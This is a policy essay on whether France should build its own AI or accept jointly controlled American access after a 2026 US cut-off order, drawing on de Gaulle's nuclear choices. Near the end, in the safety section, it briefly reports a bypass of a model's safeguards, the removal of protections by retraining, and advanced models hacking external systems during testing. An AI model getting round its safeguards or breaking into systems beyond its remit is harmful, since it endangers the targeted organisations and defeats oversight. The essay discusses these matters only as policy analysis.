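France sought EU funding for Arcadia, a military AI programme for command and control, the systems officers use to follow a battle and direct their forces. The companies involved include Mistral and the defence manufacturers Thales and Safran. The bid failed in October. According to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026), the shortlisted bidders included around ten manufacturers from several countries, while the French project seemed "too typically French" for the time being.

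After the failure, France could still pay for Arcadia itself or offer it again with more foreign partners. But the failure exposed a disagreement that the June speeches had left out. French ministers believe a system built by French companies frees Europe from American control, while another European government may think it only replaces an American supplier with a French one. Some Germans had the same worry about French nuclear protection.

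Other Europeans wanted alternatives. At VivaTech on 17 June, the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said Europeans had to develop their own products. Le Hénanff told him that "our independence but also our survival" was at stake, and recalled that Europeans had reacted late to American dominance of cloud computing. The same day, the French economy ministry started an initiative to persuade large companies and public bodies in countries such as Germany, Spain and Belgium to buy from European suppliers. In London, Harriet Rees, the government's adviser on AI in banking, said Britain should build its own models and also form relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China. A British bank that bought from Mistral would spread its risk but still depend on a foreign supplier.

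European institutions meanwhile kept asking for American models. A Commission spokesman said in June the order strengthened the need for technological sovereignty, and the Commission then spent the summer negotiating for Mythos 5. Doing both made sense, because European networks needed protection before Europe could build an equivalent model. French governments had done the same in 1957 and 1958, when they worked on a national bomb and accepted American rockets.

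### Macron's call for cooperation

President Macron responded differently from most of the candidates to succeed him. He spoke on 17 June at the end of a G7 summit, after a meeting that included Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to an Agence France-Presse report on Boursorama, he saw some good in the American decision because it showed that Washington had understood that advanced AI can be dangerous. He wanted governments to regulate the strongest models better, to keep them from authoritarian regimes. But he objected that the American reaction was "strictly nationalist" and said the answer "cannot be non-cooperation between democracies".

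Macron accepted that some people should not have these models and asked that France be among the countries that do. In his 1958 memorandum, de Gaulle also asked for a place in a small group of countries, but he proposed an organisation through which they would decide together. In his reported remarks, Macron proposed no way for another democracy to delay or prevent an American cut-off. He was also asking for more than he offers France's own partners, since his plan for nuclear deterrence gives them no part in the final decision.

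The Americans made no such concession to France when they lifted the order two weeks later. They settled the matter with Anthropic, which made promises about its duties to the American government. In July Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was still asking the United States to work more closely with other countries on the risks of advanced models.

By the end of the year, Macron was emphasising Europe's own efforts more. On 3 December he called for more public and private investment in AI to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). Nearly six months after the order, most of the €655 million was probably still unspent, and he had little more than five months left in office.

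## When would a state refuse jointly controlled AI access and build its own?

France has no agreement with the United States on jointly controlled AI access, so it has not had to choose between one and a national programme. De Gaulle faced that choice over nuclear weapons several times, and his decisions suggest what a government with his outlook would do about AI, though the two technologies differ in ways that could lead it to decide differently.

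### How far the nuclear comparison holds

An American promise of AI access should be easier to believe than the nuclear guarantee was, because keeping it only requires leaving a service running, while honouring the guarantee would have put American cities at risk. Access also continues if Washington does nothing, whereas a president who hesitated during a Soviet invasion would have left France undefended. Both differences give a Gaullist less reason to refuse shared access.

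However, the United States might find a promise of AI access easy to break as well as easy to keep. If it had abandoned France to a Soviet army, it would have risked its own troops and probably the alliance. By contrast, it could suspend an AI model for two weeks during a trade dispute, call this a safety measure and restore access once it had what it wanted. A state might therefore trust the Americans to supply AI in a major war and still expect them to suspend access during an ordinary dispute.

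Washington may also become less willing to supply allies. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that middle powers, Europe above all, came to assume they would always have access to leading American technology because they got used to it when the United States seemed to lose little by sharing. Against a rival as strong as China, an American government cares more about staying ahead and sees more to lose from each release abroad.

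People use AI every day, whereas nuclear weapons are kept for an emergency. Losing access to AI would therefore do immediate damage in French hospitals, companies and ministries, even if France faced no enemy. This gives the supplier more leverage and a Gaullist more reason to refuse shared access. But daily use also makes refusal more damaging. Ordinary life in France did not change when de Gaulle turned down American warheads, but a French company that gave up the best American model would immediately fall behind its competitors.

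French companies seem to think so too. According to FrenchWeb's *IA : l’Europe n’a plus un problème de diagnostic*, SIA and OpinionWay surveyed about a thousand executives after the June order, and 73% said it had not changed their position. Sovereignty accounted for only 11% of the criteria they mentioned for choosing an AI product, two points more than before. The executives may still understand the danger, but as FrenchWeb points out, a company has to stay competitive now and cannot pay for Europe's industrial policy by itself.

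AI models can become outdated quickly, and of their differences from nuclear weapons, this one counts most against a state building its own. Gallois could argue for a small nuclear force because a bomb destroys a city however many bombs the other side has. Some uses of AI are similar. A model that translates documents well today will translate them just as well in two years. But a model that searches French networks for flaws protects them only if it finds those flaws before an attacker with a newer model does. Nuclear forces also age, but over years, whereas an AI model may lose much of its value for defence within months.

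The law, however, is less of an obstacle to building AI than it was to building a bomb. West Germany and South Korea came under pressure to sign a treaty that forbade them nuclear weapons, but no treaty forbids a state to train an AI model.

### When refusal becomes likely

France, West Germany and South Korea all doubted American promises, but only France built a bomb. The French case suggests five conditions that make a state likely to refuse shared control. These conditions are only a hypothesis, because they come from a few countries and one technology.

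A supplier's veto matters mainly when the two governments might disagree about using what is supplied. France and the United States had fallen out over Suez, and de Gaulle expected further disputes outside Europe. Disputes over AI are most likely to concern trade and regulation. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that when European officials were preparing talks with the Americans on AI models and chips last summer, a European Commission spokesman insisted that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". If American officials ever made access depend on changing that legislation, their veto would affect Europeans every day.

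The state must also expect the supplier to withdraw access at a bad moment. In a crisis, American officials might want the computing power for their own agencies, or fear that an ally would let the model reach an enemy. The grounds for the June order give them wide discretion. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the concern as "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to American security, which could cover almost any leading model. Axios reported that when the Commerce Department lifted the order, it kept the power to withdraw access again. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile".

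Britain's experience shows that even a close ally can lose access. Its AI Security Institute routinely tests new American models before their release. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra but did not get Mythos 5.1. By mid-October the administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The quick reversal might reassure a British minister, but a Gaullist would note that Britain's access depended on Washington's decision both times.

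A state can act on such fears only if it has the means to build its own system. The French nuclear force took around 1% of national income by the end of the 1960s, and the CEA had been doing preparatory work for years. Most states have no comparable starting point in AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026), middle and small powers are struggling to get even ordinary commercial products from American and Chinese firms. They may resent a supplier's veto as much as de Gaulle did and still accept it.

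A state is also more likely to build its own AI if the supplier has few ways to punish it while it builds. American pressure stopped the South Korean nuclear programme but only slowed the French one, because South Korea needed the United States for so much else. In AI, France is closer to South Korea's position, since a French programme would run mostly on American chips.

Finally, France could refuse shared nuclear control because it would still keep most of its American protection. American troops in West Germany stood between France and the Soviet army regardless of what de Gaulle decided. If France refused shared AI access, it would also keep some protection, but less. When an American organisation uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in widely used software and the maker repairs it, French users of that software become safer too, but this doesn't help with flaws in software that only France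 uses. France could also keep buying ordinary American models while it built its own, unless Washington objected.

Judged by these conditions, France today has reasons to refuse shared AI access, but it would struggle to pay for its own programme or to withstand American pressure while building it.

### An example of the choice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose 60 if its access were cut off. A national programme costs 10 a year and would reduce that loss to 20, because the state could fall back on its own models.

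| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Expected yearly cost of accepting | Expected yearly cost of building |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 12 |
| 25% | 15 | 15 |
| 40% | 24 | 18 |

If *p* is the yearly chance of a cut-off, a state's expected cost is 60*p* if it accepts shared access and 10 + 20*p* if it builds its own system. Building is cheaper when 40*p* is more than 10, so when the chance is above 25%.

Joint control keeps such a state from building only if the state itself puts the chance below 25%. If its ministers put the chance at 30%, the expected loss is 18 from accepting and 16 from building, so they build. If an agreement lowers their estimate to 15%, the expected loss is 9 from accepting and 13 from building, so they accept. American officials may sincerely believe that the chance is 5%, but this makes no difference until they persuade the other government.

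The answer also depends on how much the programme costs and how well it works. If it cost 20 a year, the chance would have to be above 50%, and at 40 or more the programme could never save more than it cost. The chance would also have to be above 50% if the programme cost 10 but its models fell behind and reduced the loss only to 40. A dispute that led Washington to withhold chips as well as models would weaken the programme just when the state needed it.

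De Gaulle would probably have found the method too cautious about building. People pay more for home insurance than their expected loss because they could not bear to lose their homes, and a government that thought a cut-off would be ruinous might likewise build its own AI even if the chance of one were well below 25%. The June order is one event in one year, which is too little to establish the yearly chance of a cut-off. It is even weaker evidence of the harm a long cut-off would do, since it lasted only 18 days.

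### What it would cost France

The most ambitious French plan is *Opération Prométhée*, a study that the Paris journal Le Grand Continent published on 8 July 2026. Its authors are the AI entrepreneurs Tristan Claret-Trentelivres and Aymeric Roucher, the senior civil servant Raphaël Doan, and Victor Storchan, who works on technology and finance. They want France and its European partners to create a third world centre of AI beside the United States and China. Freilich, an Austrian political magazine, summarises the main figures:

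- Investment would start at $170 billion in 2027 and exceed $300 billion in 2029, for a total of about $700 billion over three years.
- Data centres, power supply and other infrastructure would take about 95% of the money.
- Computing capacity would reach 12 gigawatts by 2029, which is about a fifth of the capacity of all French nuclear power stations.
- The programme would employ around 1,700 leading scientists.
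- Spending would equal 4.5 to 8% of French GDP, including about 1.5% a year in public money.

*Le prix de l’indépendance à l’âge de l’IA* (September 2026) explains how the plan would be financed. It puts the total at €620 billion and proposes raising several hundred billion in private capital from French savings and foreign investors. It calls the plan entirely realistic.

They modelled it on the French nuclear programme, but the public money alone would take a bigger share of national income than the nuclear force did, and the whole investment would take four to eight times as much. The total is also far more than anything the French government has promised. The €109 billion of investment announced at the Paris summit in February 2025 is about a sixth of it.

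The invented example gives a rough idea of what could justify the public share. If the programme prevented two-thirds of the damage from a cut-off, and the chance of one were 25% a year, spending 1.5% of GDP a year would be worthwhile only if a cut-off would cost France at least 9% of its GDP. That is more than the French economy lost in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Supporters can reply that the data centres would earn money every year even if Washington never cut anyone off. That income should count, but the plan then depends on finding customers, and the executives in the OpinionWay survey showed little wish to pay for sovereignty.

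France also has to carry out the plans it funds. The Court of Auditors found that the government had barely begun some priorities of its existing AI strategy, including training and help for companies adopting AI. France also went eight months between national AI coordinators, according to a question in the Assemblée nationale.

### Mistral and American chips

France can build on Mistral. When the company described its business to a committee of the Assemblée nationale, it had 1,000 staff, a €12 billion valuation and a target of €1 billion in revenue by the end of that year. But the plan would need about €150 billion in 2027 alone. Mistral has not put France among the leaders, and Claret-Trentelivres and colleagues imply as much when they write of the country seriously entering the race within three years.

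Mistral itself relies on foreign companies. After it raised a record sum on 8 September, Dulin (2026) wrote in *L'IA souveraine en location* that the capital came from the South Korean company Samsung, and the processors and distribution from the American companies Nvidia and Microsoft, respectively. France supplied the land, the electricity and the engineers. Dulin is an executive at a French AI company that works for the defence industry, so he has an interest in more support for French suppliers, but his list of foreign contributions is hard to dispute.

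France's dependence on American chips will probably grow as it builds its own AI. Euronews' *As the US and China race ahead in AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia is investing almost $10 billion in Europe while Paris pushes for AI sovereignty. A data centre full of Nvidia chips gives France more control than hosted access does. Chips already in France would keep working after an American export ban, much as the bombers' American tankers could fly without American permission. But France could not add to or replace them, and an AI programme has to do so every few years to keep up.

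In the 1960s France finished its hydrogen bomb without the American computers it wanted, and the bomb did not depend on the success of Plan Calcul, the French programme to build a domestic computer industry. Today, however, France could not train a leading AI model without advanced chips. *Compétition mondiale sur l'IA, la France dans un corner auto-infligé* (Pillot 2026), an economist's assessment of *Opération Prométhée*, also raises the need for chips as a difficulty, along with the shortage of finance and the risk that American companies would capture most of the value.

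Europe has some leverage in return. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuits on the most advanced chips, including those that American companies design. A European threat to withhold machines or maintenance would give an American government reason to reconsider a long cut-off. But the Dutch government would have to make that threat, risking one of the country's largest companies for French access to AI.

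### Less than a full programme

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of AI export controls and cyber defence, doubts that states should aim to build their own models. It concludes that countries with little or no AI capability cannot realistically keep pace in training the strongest models, and that the gap will probably widen. This conclusion is less certain for France, which starts from a better position than most of those countries. The study argues that sovereignty depends on never being helpless, and recommends that states learn to test, contain and run whatever models they can obtain, while keeping a fallback of their own.

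The cheapest fallback is a stock of open-weight models, which no supplier can recall and French engineers can adapt. These models have generally trailed the best closed ones by months. Although that lag matters little for paperwork, it is a serious disadvantage in finding software flaws before an attacker does. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing new ones. A state that relied on such models would still need to check them for hidden faults and own enough computers to run them.

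Even a mediocre fallback can be worth having. In the invented example, suppose a reserve of open-weight models and computers costs 1 a year and reduces the loss in a cut-off from 60 to 40. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 5%. With the reserve in place, a full national programme costing 10 a year would save only another 20, so it would be justified only if that chance were above 50%. A government with a cheap reserve therefore has less reason to refuse shared control. The reserve does not satisfy a state that needs the strongest model in a crisis, because an older model helps least then.

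A state could also seek independence in only some fields. Bradford (2026), in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, rejects both the "illusion" of total technological sovereignty and resignation to becoming an American vassal. In *Ne pas fracturer l’IA planétaire ?*, the business writers Clech and Pavanello (2026) propose a blunter version, which would give up the race in large general-purpose models and invest in industrial AI, in "world models" that learn how physical surroundings behave, and in setting standards.

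Such a policy would suit France in fields where it already has strong industries and good data. It would also give France something that American companies need, so Washington would lose more by cutting France off. But if general models keep improving, they may overtake the specialised ones. The policy would also leave France dependent on others for cyber defence, where the June order caused the most concern.

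Europeans could also pool their money. Groupe d’études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank, called for massive, coordinated European investment in AI infrastructure and warned that by 2030 the price of economic and technological freedom would be "that of GPUs", the chips that run most AI. France accounts for about a sixth of the European Union's economy, so spending on the scale of *Opération Prométhée* would take around 1% of the Union's GDP, close to the share of its own GDP that France spent on its nuclear force.

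Pooling makes the programme affordable but raises the question of control again. If several governments had to agree before France could use a European model, France would have replaced an American veto with European ones. De Gaulle ended the nuclear project with West Germany and Italy even though it threatened French control less than this would. A smaller country that could never build its own model would lose nothing by joining and might gain a vote. French officials would also have to accept data centres and suppliers in other countries, and the failure of Arcadia suggests that their partners will insist on having them.

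### What suppliers and researchers have proposed

So far, allied governments have mainly asked to join the group that gets American models early. Four days after the June order, G7 leaders were considering a route to access for "trusted partners", according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that strategic partners should take part in the process so that countries apply similar standards instead of having them imposed. His proposal is closer to joint control because partners would help write the rules. As reported, neither proposal would let a partner stop the United States from cutting off access.

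In practice, Washington still decides who gets access. Anthropic had earlier planned to extend Mythos access to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries through Project Glasswing, and in July it was continuing that work with the administration. Constantin (2026) describes power over access passing from the companies to the government in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Shortly before the July NATO summit in Ankara, Stanciuc (2026) expected the argument about access to stay outside the formal sessions, in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*.

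*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the American government, its allies and leading Western AI companies jointly build large computing clusters and train advanced models on them. It compares the project to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members share the cost of equipment that none could easily afford alone. It lists Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway as possible partners, but not France.

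De Gaulle would have seen jointly controlled AI access as something like the Multilateral Force (MLF). Members would have access to far more computing power than France could buy, but under American leadership. Sharing the cost does not settle who may run the finished model or where the copies are kept, and a Gaullist government would ask about both before asking about the price.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a different kind of promise, a "sovereignty guarantee", in which a leading state credibly assures other states that its AI will not threaten their security. Mechanisms in AI chips would let those states verify how the leading state uses them. It could show, for instance, that it had set up new AI-based military systems only for defence, so nuclear-armed states would keep a credible deterrent. According to the paper, leading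 states would probably much prefer this to giving up their advantage or sharing the technology.

That would meet a French concern, since an AI system that could find missile submarines would endanger the French nuclear force. But it would not give French hospitals or ministries a model to use. It also relies on chips not yet in service and on a supplier letting weaker states inspect it.

Companies hope to fill the gap these proposals leave. A. J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with the Americans where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells AI to such governments, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

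### Terms for a Gaullist state

Joint control that satisfied a Gaullist would have to let France keep using a model when Washington objected, and for long enough to matter.

| Term | What France would ask for | What the United States would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A complete copy in a French data centre | The ability to recall the model or repair its safeguards |
| Computing power | Enough chips in France, with spares, to run the model for essential services | The ability to stop French use by switching off a server |
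| Emergency use | No need for American consent in listed emergencies, such as an attack on French networks | Control when misuse could do most harm |
| Updates | New versions within a fixed time of their American release | Time to secure its own systems first |
| Exit | Long notice, and the right to keep running the last version | The option of a sudden cut-off |

The obvious precedent for emergencies is the Nassau agreement, which let Britain alone judge when its supreme national interests were at stake. France would want the same right to decide that an emergency had begun, because Washington would regain its veto if it had to agree that a situation qualified as an emergency.

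Encryption could divide control more finely than two metal keys did. An American company could place an encrypted copy of the weights in France and split the key between several parties. If the United States and France each held one part and both parts were needed, either country could block the copy's use, as with the Thor missiles. If a European agency held a third part and any two were enough, Washington alone could not block France, but France would still need another holder's part. De Gaulle would have wanted the French part to be enough by itself in an emergency, but once France had opened the copy, nobody could lock it again.

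The licence's default terms also matter. If Washington hesitated, France could lose access under a licence that lapsed unless renewed, but would keep it under one that continued until Washington gave notice.

Access to new models is the hardest term to secure. France could store weights and chips, but the United States could honour every other term and still leave it with an outdated model by withholding the next one. Britain has a similar problem with Trident, though a missile stays useful for decades. To reduce this dependence, France would have to ask for training methods as well as models, because the Americans could not take knowledge back. Those methods would help France build its own models, so commercial reasons alone would lead American companies to resist sharing them.

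De Gaulle might have refused even these terms, as he refused Polaris, although that offer gave the United States no veto over a French launch. A less strict government could accept them until it could build its own system, much as France ran its first submarine reactor on American uranium.

### The safety objection

American officials could object that each of these concessions would weaken control over dangerous uses. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that prompted the June order might have let users get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic could add a safeguard for all users at once because the model ran on computers it controlled. The company could not have forced one onto a copy in a French data centre, and anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to remove its protections.

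Extra copies also create more opportunities for theft. If each site had an independent 2% chance a year of losing the weights, the chance that at least one of ten sites lost them would be about 18% a year. Washington would also find it hard to give copies only to France, because Germany and Poland would ask for the same terms. Ball had a similar fear when he argued against nuclear help for France in 1963. McNamara's case for a single centre of control also applies, because an ally that used an unrestricted model for a cyberattack could bring the United States into a conflict it had not chosen.

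French officials could answer that American control has not prevented dangerous behaviour either. Mint reports that advanced models hacked into external systems during testing, and that the targets reportedly included an Australian government website. This is a good argument for letting allies test the models, as Britain does, but a weaker one for giving them copies, because American mistakes do not show that an ally would handle its copy safely.

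In the 1960s, American refusals to help did not stop France from building the bomb, and Washington had no control over the result. France is less likely to build a leading AI model by itself, so American officials can refuse to share model weights with less fear of creating an independent rival. But without an agreement, French agencies could turn to open-weight models, whose safeguards no supplier can enforce. Those models would probably be weaker and therefore less dangerous, at least at first.

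The two governments could more easily agree on long notice before a cut-off and fixed dates for updates, which would make France more secure without letting it remove a model's protections. Chips on French soil would help too, as long as the supplier still controlled the software. The governments would disagree most over a copy of the model that France could open alone. Washington might allow one for defending networks, under agreed security inspections, and refuse one that France could use for attacks. But the ability to find flaws serves both purposes, so inspectors could not stop France from using a defensive copy for attacks once it had opened it.
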